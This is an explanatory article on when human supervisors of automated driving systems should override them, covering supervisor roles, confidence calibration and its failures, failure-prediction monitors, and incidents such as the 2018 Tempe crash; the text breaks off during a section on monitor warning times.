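# When should a human supervisor override an automated driving system whose confidence is unreliable?

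## Who supervises an automated driving system, and what can they do?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle, and monitors the road, for long stretches without a human at the controls. Such systems still depend on supervisors, people in the vehicle or at a remote desk whose job is to watch the system, advise it or take over from it. A supervisor sometimes notices a sign of trouble, such as the car holding its speed towards a row of cones, or a message on a remote screen showing that the software cannot classify something in the lane. The supervisor can then leave the system alone or override it, which means replacing the behaviour it has chosen.

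The supervisor often has little time to decide whether to override the system. A robotaxi service opened in London in September 2026 with a human in the driver's seat. According to Bangor University, that person must recognise a difficulty, decide what to do and perhaps take control within seconds. Two days before the launch, an operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration for the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. The decision is harder still because the system's confidence, its numerical estimate of how likely an output is to be right, can be high when the output is wrong.

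### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and regulators usually describe automation by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels matter to a supervisor mainly because they determine who must watch the road. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver must watch, even if a Level 2 car is steering and keeping its distance. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and the user may look away but must be ready to take over on request. The user may get at least a few seconds to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. If the user does not respond, the car may stop in its lane. At Level 4, the system needs no human to take over. When it cannot continue safely, it must bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called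 a minimal risk condition. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

The levels define the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so a car can change levels during a trip, and the person's duty to watch can start or stop as it does. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but the driver of a Level 2 car also counts as a supervisor here because that driver faces the same choice between overriding and waiting.

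The automation levels are a poor guide to how much remote staff need to do, because a Level 4 vehicle may need no driver and still need a lot of human help.

### The kinds of supervisor

The driver of a partly automated car watches continuously and has the controls at hand. A Level 3 user has the same controls but may be reading when the takeover request comes. A test driver's role is closer to that of the driver in a partly automated car. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the system and can "immediately" take physical control at any time. Companies that carry passengers with such a person on board usually call that person a safety driver.

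Two other kinds of supervisor work remotely. Under the California rules, a remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant may not do this but can give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and can alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. This last power appears to let an assistant order a stop without a request from the vehicle, but the assistant would have to be watching the right vehicle at the right moment, which staffing makes unlikely. Remote agents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, respond to requests from the cars. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or more than 40 vehicles per agent, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026).

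Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the contrast between "driver" and "assistant" is too crude. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* divides the work into six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version. He uses "supervisor" more narrowly than usual, only for people who monitor continuously. The last column below adds what each role implies for overriding.

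| Koopman's role | What the person does | Power to override |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one control continuously, such as steering | Already has that control; may be able to take the others |
| Supervisor | Monitors the system and steps in unasked | Yes, at any moment |
| Decision-maker | Answers a question or approves a plan at the system's request | Only by rejecting or correcting what the system puts forward |
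| Responder | Handles a vehicle that is stuck, has crashed or has left its intended conditions | Yes, but only once normal operation has broken down |
| Standby | Waits to fill one of the other roles | None while waiting |
| Maintainer | Charges, inspects, calibrates and diagnoses the vehicle | Can end a trip after a malfunction warning; no part in an emergency |

The line between supervisor and decision-maker matters most here, and Koopman draws it by asking who has to notice the problem. A supervisor must notice it without help. A decision-maker can rely on the system to send a request, and has no chance to act if none arrives, or if the vehicle moves before the answer does. Koopman recounts an older case of the second kind in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi run by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian and sent a crash alert to its operations centre, but its software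 misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the person trapped underneath. (Who should answer for a remote assistant's bad advice is a matter of dispute between Koopman and the industry.)

### Where supervisors work in late 2026

Uber and the British company Wayve launched the London service on 3 September with Ford Mustang Mach-E cars and safety authorisation for 15 vehicles. Each car has a person behind the wheel who can grab it or tap the brakes, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*. The law requires a human driver because the cars hold private hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Britain's separate permit route for driverless taxis, open since May, remained unused. Safety drivers were still in the cars in the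 second half of November, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Waymo's own London cars also carry a safety driver, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that the company's public debut in Britain will come no earlier than 2027. In Zagreb, the Croatian company Verne runs a service on technology from China's Pony.ai, also with a supervisor on board.

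Many robotaxis in the United States, China and the Gulf run with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo alone operated in 14 American cities by September. Every company running uncrewed vehicles on public roads still has remote operators of some kind.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless vehicles drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break in San Francisco. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways*, reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but kept running freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. Its driverless rides on city streets continued.

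### What an override looks like, and how long there is for it

The mildest override is to refuse or change a proposed action, and it usually happens while the vehicle is stationary. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes the procedure for the company's robotaxis. When the software cannot determine a safe and legal way forward, the car stops. An agent at the dispatch centre then picks one of several manoeuvres the software has already generated, or draws a path on the screen. The company aims to do this in seconds, though a hard case may hold the car for a minute. Before the car moves, the software checks the path again in case a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, and it rejects any path that breaks its driving rules. The agent can therefore reject the system's plan but cannot force it to follow another.

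A driver who is in doubt while the hazard is still some way off can slow down to gain time for a second look. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so easing off will not slow it enough when a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead.

Stopping the vehicle is a stronger intervention. A person in the car can press the brake or an emergency button, while a remote supervisor may have only what Koopman calls a "Big Red Button". A stop can take a second or two, or much longer, depending on the vehicle's speed and whether it must first find a suitable place. California DMV defines the minimal risk condition as a way "to reduce the risk of a crash". Some risk may remain, since a stationary vehicle can itself be a hazard. The state has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a vehicle that stops in an active traffic lane and needs a human to move it.

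A stopped automated car can do harm even without a collision. In March 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, got in and, after nearly a minute, drove it away. The episode lasted under three minutes, which is quick when someone has to come to the car in person, and the police said it had no serious consequences.

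When a hazard is already close, a supervisor overrides the system by braking hard or steering by hand. A safety driver has seconds at most to do this, and California's standard for test drivers allows no preparation. A Level 3 user may get a few seconds' notice, but a car at 110 km/h travels more than 90 metres in three seconds. A remote driver also loses time to the data link. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, cites an incident in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left on a light that looked yellow in the video feed but had already turned red.

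### Four possible outcomes

The value of any override depends on what the system would have done if left alone, which the supervisor cannot see. Combining that with the supervisor's choice to override or not gives four cases.

| | The system would have crashed | The system would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor overrides | Needed override: it may prevent the crash, or come too late to do so | Unneeded override: it may cost only a delay, or may itself cause a crash |
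| The supervisor leaves the system alone | Unneeded restraint: the crash happens | Needed restraint: the trip continues safely |

"Unneeded restraint" means holding back when the situation called for action. The supervisor has to decide whether to override without knowing whether the situation calls for it, and may not find out afterwards. Holding back lets the supervisor see what the system does next, but an override prevents this. The operator near Big Ben may have prevented a collision or interrupted a car that was about to handle the junction well, and a smooth recovery looks much the same in both cases. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of system failures, unless someone reconstructs what would have happened without them.

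Koopman describes a case that illustrates the risk in the upper right cell. In January 2024, a remote operator's wrong command sent a Waymo car through a red light. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car; nobody reported an injury. This may be the same case that Cummings cites. It isn't an exact match for the cell, because the system had asked for the operator's advice, but it shows how human input can create a danger.

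The lower row applies even when nobody makes a decision. If a driverless car heads into a construction zone, sends no request and has nobody monitoring it, the outcome is the same as if a supervisor had watched and done nothing.

### What a confidence number is

A supervisor trying to guess which column applies may be able to use the system's confidence. Driving software produces many outputs each second, and it can give each one a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, for how likely that output is to be right. The number's meaning depends on the output.

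The system's confidence may concern an object's class, such as whether it is a pedestrian or a shadow, or a school bus or an ordinary vehicle. It may also concern the state of an object already identified, such as the colour of a traffic light. The system has a separate confidence in each prediction, for instance that a cyclist will keep straight on and not swerve around a parked van. It may also score its plans, and Motional describes a case of low confidence at this stage, in which a car has several options and none is clearly best.

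None of these is the probability of a safe outcome. If a system brakes for both dogs and children, it hardly matters that it is only 55% sure which one is in the road. Another system might correctly identify every cone and barrier at a road closure with 99% confidence, yet plan a dangerous route between them. And if a manoeuvre is safe only when three outputs are all correct, then even if each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

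Many supervisors see only the effects of the system's confidence score, not the score itself. A remote assistant sees a stopped car and a question, and a Level 3 user hears a takeover request. Koopman observes that a system sure enough of its decisions to act would not need to ask a person for an opinion. If confidence stays high while the output is wrong, the confidence score will not trigger a request for help, and only someone who is already watching can step in. How often a supervisor should expect this depends on the system's calibration, meaning whether, for example, outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

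## How far can the system's stated confidence be trusted?

If a detector reports 90% confidence that a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, finding out whether it is one doesn't show whether 90% was the right figure. Engineers therefore collect thousands of outputs, sort them into bins by confidence, and count how many in each bin were right. The reliability table below shows the results for 1,000 invented detections.

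| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 (overconfident) |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 (overconfident) |
| 0.55 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.10 (underconfident) |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

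ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total number of detections, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those in the bin that were correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The sum is zero for a perfectly calibrated system. For the table, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07, so confidence differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

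A low ECE is only limited evidence that confidence can be trusted, partly because the result depends on the bins. If all 1,000 detections go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.80 and the ECE drops to 0.05, because the underconfident detections offset some of the overconfident ones. If the detector gave every detection a confidence of 0.80, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would not help distinguish good detections from bad. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, treats ECE as a secondary measure for this reason.

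The average is also a poor guide to accuracy in the scene in front of the car. Suppose 30 of the 600 detections in the top row came from roadworks, and only 12 of those were right. The detector would be 40% accurate at roadworks despite a confidence of about 95%, and the row would still show 90% accuracy.

ECE can also leave out the most dangerous errors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime street images only, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset. At night, all five lost at least half of their accuracy, measured by how well they found objects and placed boxes around them. Yet three detectors from the YOLO family, which process an image in a single pass, stayed well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.021 in clear daylight and about 0.014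 at night. The smallest of the three found 45% of the people in the clear images but only 25% in the night images. Its ECE did not rise, because the formula counts only the boxes a detector draws and so leaves out the pedestrians it misses.

The other two detectors were poorly calibrated even in daylight. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The choice of detector affected calibration more than the weather did, so a supervisor cannot assume that a rule of thumb for trusting one vehicle's confidence will work for another.

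### Why confidence goes wrong

A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories in its training data. If it has no category for "something else", it can give an unfamiliar object a high score for whichever category the object resembles most. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) regards overconfidence in such situations as the critical weakness of machine learning. One of his examples is freshly poured concrete, which two companies' robotaxis failed to recognize because the construction markings were not close enough to the training data. In his view, many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle does not detect that it should ask for help.

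Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this problem on a driverless racing car that classifies the bend ahead from the cones along the track. They kept 268 images with no clear answer, such as fallen or randomly placed cones, for testing only. A standard network classified 68% of the ordinary test images correctly, yet its confidence scores were generally high. A second network, which could assign belief to a set of answers such as "medium or hard left", reached 76%, and its uncertainty rose clearly on the ambiguous images. The team used this uncertainty to slow the car. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 184 ordinary test images, all from one racing team.

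Confidence can also become unreliable on a familiar road when conditions change. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove a small camera-guided car around an indoor track. They trained a network to estimate the probability that the car would still be close enough to its proper line up to 50 frames later. They tested the network with darkened images, blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed processing. The network's expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged 0.274 across the four disturbances.

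The network's confidence was also almost no help in detecting disturbed images. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was about 0.54. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen disturbed image above a randomly chosen undisturbed one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Errors in confidence can also arise when a system combines separate predictions to estimate the risk of a path. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) measured calibration before and after this step in a simulated driving system that combines the car's own sensors with roadside ones. The system predicts how nearby road users will move, then computes the collision risk of each path the car could take. The ECE was 0.026 for whether a detected object existed and 0.008 for which of several movements it would make, but 0.073 for the collision risk of a path. One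 likely reason is that the calculation multiplies the separate probabilities as if road users moved independently, when they actually react to each other.

The system overstated risk in the middle of the scale. Where it predicted a risk of 0.35, the observed collision rate was 0.24, and where it predicted 0.75, the observed rate was 0.57. It understated risk at the bottom, where 2.9% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user, or 7.1% when the system used only the car's own sensors. A supervisor who had learned to discount the system's middling risks would be badly wrong to treat a predicted zero as safe. The researchers tested constant-speed paths against recorded traffic that could not react to them, so these figures are not crash rates for a real car.

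Other planners also tend to overestimate risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which planners designed to keep collision risk below a limit had far fewer collisions than the limit allowed. An overcautious vehicle may freeze when every path looks too risky. But great uncertainty can also make a path look safer than it is. If the system is very uncertain about a cyclist's position, it spreads the probability over a wide area, so only a little falls in the car's path. The computed risk can then drop below the limit at which the car would brake, an effect known as probability dilution.

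*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested navigation among pedestrians and found that plans succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence was well calibrated, although the routes became somewhat longer and slower. Predicting pedestrians' positions more accurately did not always produce better plans.

### Recalibration and ensembles

The cheapest repair leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. The best-known method, temperature scaling, turns a confidence c into log-odds, divides by a constant T, and turns the result back into a confidence. For an output with two possible answers, the formula is:

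c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(c / (1 − c))

Engineers choose the temperature T using labelled examples that the network did not see in training. If T is 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and one of 0.75 becomes 0.63. The order of the scores does not change, so a wrong output that ranked above a right one still ranks above it.

The method's weakness is that its labelled examples come from the past. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on new varieties within familiar categories, comparable to showing a cement mixer to a detector trained on delivery vans and lorries. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.4 percentage points for familiar varieties, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 points for new ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found no benefit under simulated cloud. The average ECE for one group of models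 was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration can make calibration worse under severe changes.

None of those studies involved driving, but the small car on the indoor track gave a similar result. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE under the four disturbances only from 0.274 to 0.218. Mao and colleagues reduced it to 0.116 by averaging predictions over slightly altered copies of each image and raising T for more unusual images. They measured how unusual an image was by how badly a second network, trained to reconstruct normal camera images, reconstructed it. This is the most encouraging result here, because the adjustment worked on kinds of disturbance that it had not been fitted to. But the track was only about 20 metres around, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can miss an unfamiliar layout made up of ordinary-looking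 parts.

Recalibration also does not help with objects that the detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which a more flexible adjustment improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

Conformal prediction is a method with a mathematical guarantee. If engineers set a safety margin wide enough to have held in 90% of past drives, for example, the method guarantees that it will hold in about 90% of future ones. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) states that this guarantee requires past and future drives to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The first winter in a new city could break that assumption, and so could a change to the planning software, since the method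 requires the same procedure before and after calibration.

Another approach is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If the networks in this "ensemble" disagree, the input may be unfamiliar. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used five networks to predict whether road users at an intersection would go straight, turn or stop. The ensemble's confidence separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with about 0.86 for each network alone. The ensemble's AUROC was still 0.91 at an unfamiliar intersection in Bulgaria, but it fell to 0.79 at one in the United States.

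The ensemble was slightly more confident on average in Bulgaria than at the intersection where it had trained, even though its predictions were less accurate. Networks that learn from the same data can share the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer. Ensembles also multiply the computation required, and *Beyond Accuracy* found that they helped only partially when conditions changed.

### Can a separate monitor do better?

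Engineers can train a second network to predict when the driving network will fail, rather than rely on the system's own confidence. This monitor might use as input the driving network's internal features, the numbers it computes between the camera image and the final plan. Engineers hope these features contain signs of difficulty that are missing from the plan.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested that hope in September, using recorded drives and a planner called VAD, which turns camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. A path counted as a failure if it strayed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that used the planner's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868. Another used only the vehicle's state (such as its speed), the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned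 path, and reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to this second monitor produced 0.917, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This test is partly circular, because the definition of failure depends on the planned path. The researchers therefore repeated it with failures that depended on information the second monitor did not receive. The second monitor again scored higher than the monitor with internal features for contact with the edge of the road, at 0.818 against 0.780. Both scored only about 0.70 for passing within a metre of another road user.

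A remote supervisor who can see the car's speed and planned path may therefore lose little by not seeing inside the network. But a person may not read those signs as well as a trained monitor can. The high scores also come partly from easy distinctions between types of driving. When failure meant heading in the wrong direction, the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are more common in turns. On sharply curved paths, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor performed close to chance. The recordings also could not show what would have happened if the car had followed its plan, and a path that differs from a human's may be safe.

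### From an alarm to a probability

A monitor can rank failures well and still give mostly false alarms, because AUROC takes no account of how rare failures are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 short windows of driving ends in failure if nobody steps in. An alarm sounds in 90% of the windows that end in failure and in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 end in failure, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe windows. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are genuine, or about 1.8%. The general formula is:

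P(failure | alarm) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate of failure, s is the share of failures that the alarm catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. If "failure" means a crash, the result estimates the failure probability p, the chance that the system will crash in this situation if left alone.

The alarm raises the probability of failure almost eighteenfold, yet about 98 in 100 alarms are false. Silence lowers the probability to about 1 in 9,500, but 10 of the 100 failures occur without an alarm.

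The base rate also affects what can be learned from tests. In the VAD recordings, failures made up 13% to 31% of frames under the definitions for which the audit gives an overall rate. At a base rate of 31%, the alarm in this example would be right about 89% of the time. A supervisor who had seen it in such a test would trust it far too much on the road.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly. If each window lasts ten seconds, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a failure roughly every three hours. That estimate is much too high for a robotaxi in everyday traffic, but it might not be for one in a badly marked construction zone. The supervisor has to decide which kind of driving the present scene belongs to, and there may be few records of similar scenes.

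The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it can change with conditions. On the indoor track, the network's AUROC for telling safe moments from unsafe ones fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in the dark. An alarm based on its score could not have kept both its original catch rate and its original false-alarm rate. The table shows what an alarm would mean under different assumptions if it still caught 90% of failures.

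| Base rate of failure | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 15% | 8.3% |

When failures are rare, a tenfold error in the base rate produces nearly a tenfold error in the estimated chance that an alarm signals a real failure. The share of failures caught affects this estimate less. If the system caught 60% of failures instead of 90%, the chance would fall from 1.8% to 1.2%, though many more failures would come without warning.

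Even fairly good information can leave the chance of failure after an alarm very uncertain. If the base rate is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, and the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 8%, that chance could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.7%. More calibration on familiar roads won't narrow the range much if the doubt is about whether this road is like them. A supervisor who treats the middle of the range as the probability is choosing a figure that the evidence doesn't single out. Worst-case decision rules start from the whole range instead.

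## What happens to confidence in the seconds before an incident?

A supervisor may learn more from how a confidence score changes than from a single score that leaves the chance of failure uncertain. Before an incident, confidence can follow three patterns. It may fall steadily as the situation gets worse. It may be unstable, with the score jumping up and down or the system switching between classifications of the same object. Or it may show no visible change, either because the system is sure of a wrong answer or because it has not detected the hazard and so has no score to lower. An incident with no visible change in confidence and no warning is called a silent failure.

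Researchers often measure a separate monitor's risk score instead of the driving system's own confidence. A steady rise in that score corresponds to a steady decline in confidence.

### Steady decline

The most encouraging early warnings come from an older and simpler test. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) studied a network that steers a simulated car along a lane from camera images. They measured uncertainty as the spread among several steering outputs for the same image. These outputs came either from an ensemble of networks or from running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. Their monitor raised an alarm when the spread exceeded a threshold set during normal driving.

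The simulations contained more than 250 failures, and the alarms came several seconds before most of them. The ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. But the failures came from conditions such as snow and darkness, or from faults the researchers put into the network. These causes persist, so the uncertainty probably had more time to build than it would if a pedestrian stepped into the road.

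More recent work covers city traffic. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for three networks that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. The monitor combines a network's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map into one risk score. The researchers trained it to give high scores in the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. On simulated test routes, the average score rose gradually before collisions with moving road users and rose more before collisions with fixed objects.

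The average score can rise gradually even if the score on each route jumps suddenly, as long as the jumps come at different moments. Many scores also never rose far enough to trigger an alarm. On DriveTransformer, one of the networks, about half of the failures got no alert in the last two seconds, even at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of safe frames.

Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with a score for how much the car's plans and controls had recently changed. That score reached an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.810 on the three networks, so frequent changes of plan are themselves a warning sign. The monitor did better, at 0.833 to 0.868. Advani and colleagues found that the internal features of VAD, one of the same three networks, added nothing to a monitor trained on the car's speed, command and planned path. Liang and colleagues did not test a monitor of that kind, so some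 of their monitor's advantage may come from its training rather than the internal features.

### An unstable signal: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her.

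| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Not in the car's path |
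| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | Not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering around it is no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alarm sounds; the system plans a gradual slowdown |

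The system detected an object in the road more than five seconds before the crash but could not predict where it was going. To predict a path, the system combined the object's previous positions with a goal typical of that kind of object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. Whenever the system reclassified the object, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the previous classification.

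Each change of label therefore removed the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in the 1.1 seconds during which the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other". A system that had kept the earlier positions could have used that movement to predict that she would enter the car's lane. Uber's system instead predicted after each change that the object would stay still, and if the "vehicle" label persisted, that it would travel along the lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

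The label "pedestrian" might have helped, but the system never used it. The system was also not designed to assign a goal to pedestrians who were not at a crossing, though it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measuring their speed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

The table is evidence of unstable classification, but it does not contain confidence scores. A label can switch because two possibilities are almost equally likely, with "vehicle" at 51% one moment and 49% the next. It can also switch from one highly confident answer to another. A supervisor with access to the scores would have seen doubt in the first case and apparent certainty in the second, but the published record does not show which occurred.

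The operator could not see the changing labels. The tablet in the car showed the route and the vehicle's movement, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. It did not alert her to the danger ahead until the final 0.2 seconds.

Part of that delay was deliberate. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system relied on the operator to act during the pause but did not alert her when it began. She was looking down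 towards the centre console for most of the last six seconds, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

When the one-second period ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the speed of a crash, so the car sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

A simpler system might have given an earlier warning. Uber's system automatically switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement and found that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and its brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other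 three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results are probably a best case.

### Confidence that arrives too late

The Tempe data show what the system thought an object was, but a stop-sign experiment also shows how sure several detectors were. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five image detectors as a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They averaged the five confidence scores and checked whether the average had reached 0.75 by the distance at which the car would need to start stopping. The team used this formula for stopping distance in metres:

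stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here, s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt, the stopping distance is about 26 metres, and the experiments used 25.55 metres.

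With a clear view in good weather, average confidence passed 0.75 well before that point and kept rising. The team tested about 2,000 combinations of weather, light and obstacles, and many also gave good results. The examples below are among the cases it selected to show how detection can fail.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance hides part of the sign, clear day | About 0 | Passed 0.75 at less than 13.55 m |
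| Ambulance, daytime rain | About 0.05 | Rose in steps, passing 0.75 at 11 to 12 m |
| Ambulance, rain at night | Close to 0 | Reached 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m, then reached 0.75 near 12.55 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | About 0.40 | Rose to 0.70, fell to 0.42, and stayed high only from about 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | About 0.02 | Passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 m |

At 30 mph, the car covers the 13 metres between 25.55 m and 12.55 m in about one second. The rainy cases are worse than the table suggests, because the team used the dry-road stopping distance for every case. Its example for wet asphalt gives a stopping distance of 50.72 m, so on a road that slippery the car would have needed to recognise the sign about two seconds earlier still. Good calibration would not solve this, since a confidence score can match the detector's accuracy and still become high too late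 for the car to stop.

In the night-time rain, confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.55 over 3 metres, which took less than a quarter of a second. A person would have little chance of noticing the drop on a screen, let alone interpreting it. With the altered sign, average confidence fell further, from about 0.65 when the car was more than 34 metres away to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres. A planner that had started to brake for the sign might have stopped braking at that point.

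The five detectors' scores moved closer together as their confidence in the altered sign fell to near zero, an example of how detectors in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Vassilev and colleagues treat low average confidence with little disagreement as an indication that all the detectors are failing together. All five scores would also be close to zero on an empty roadside, so a supervisor's display would need information that a sign should be there to distinguish the two cases.

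These figures do not describe the confidence of any robotaxi. The detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs. A robotaxi might also have a map showing the stop sign. The simulated car kept a constant speed and did not use the scores to decide when to brake, so the experiment did not test whether late detection would have caused a crash.

### How much warning can a monitor give?

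A separate monitor can combine evidence from the whole driving system instead of relying on one detector. Cheng, Briand and Xie built one for Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and tested it in simulation (*EvoEye*, 2026). It estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds from a quarter of a second of messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software.

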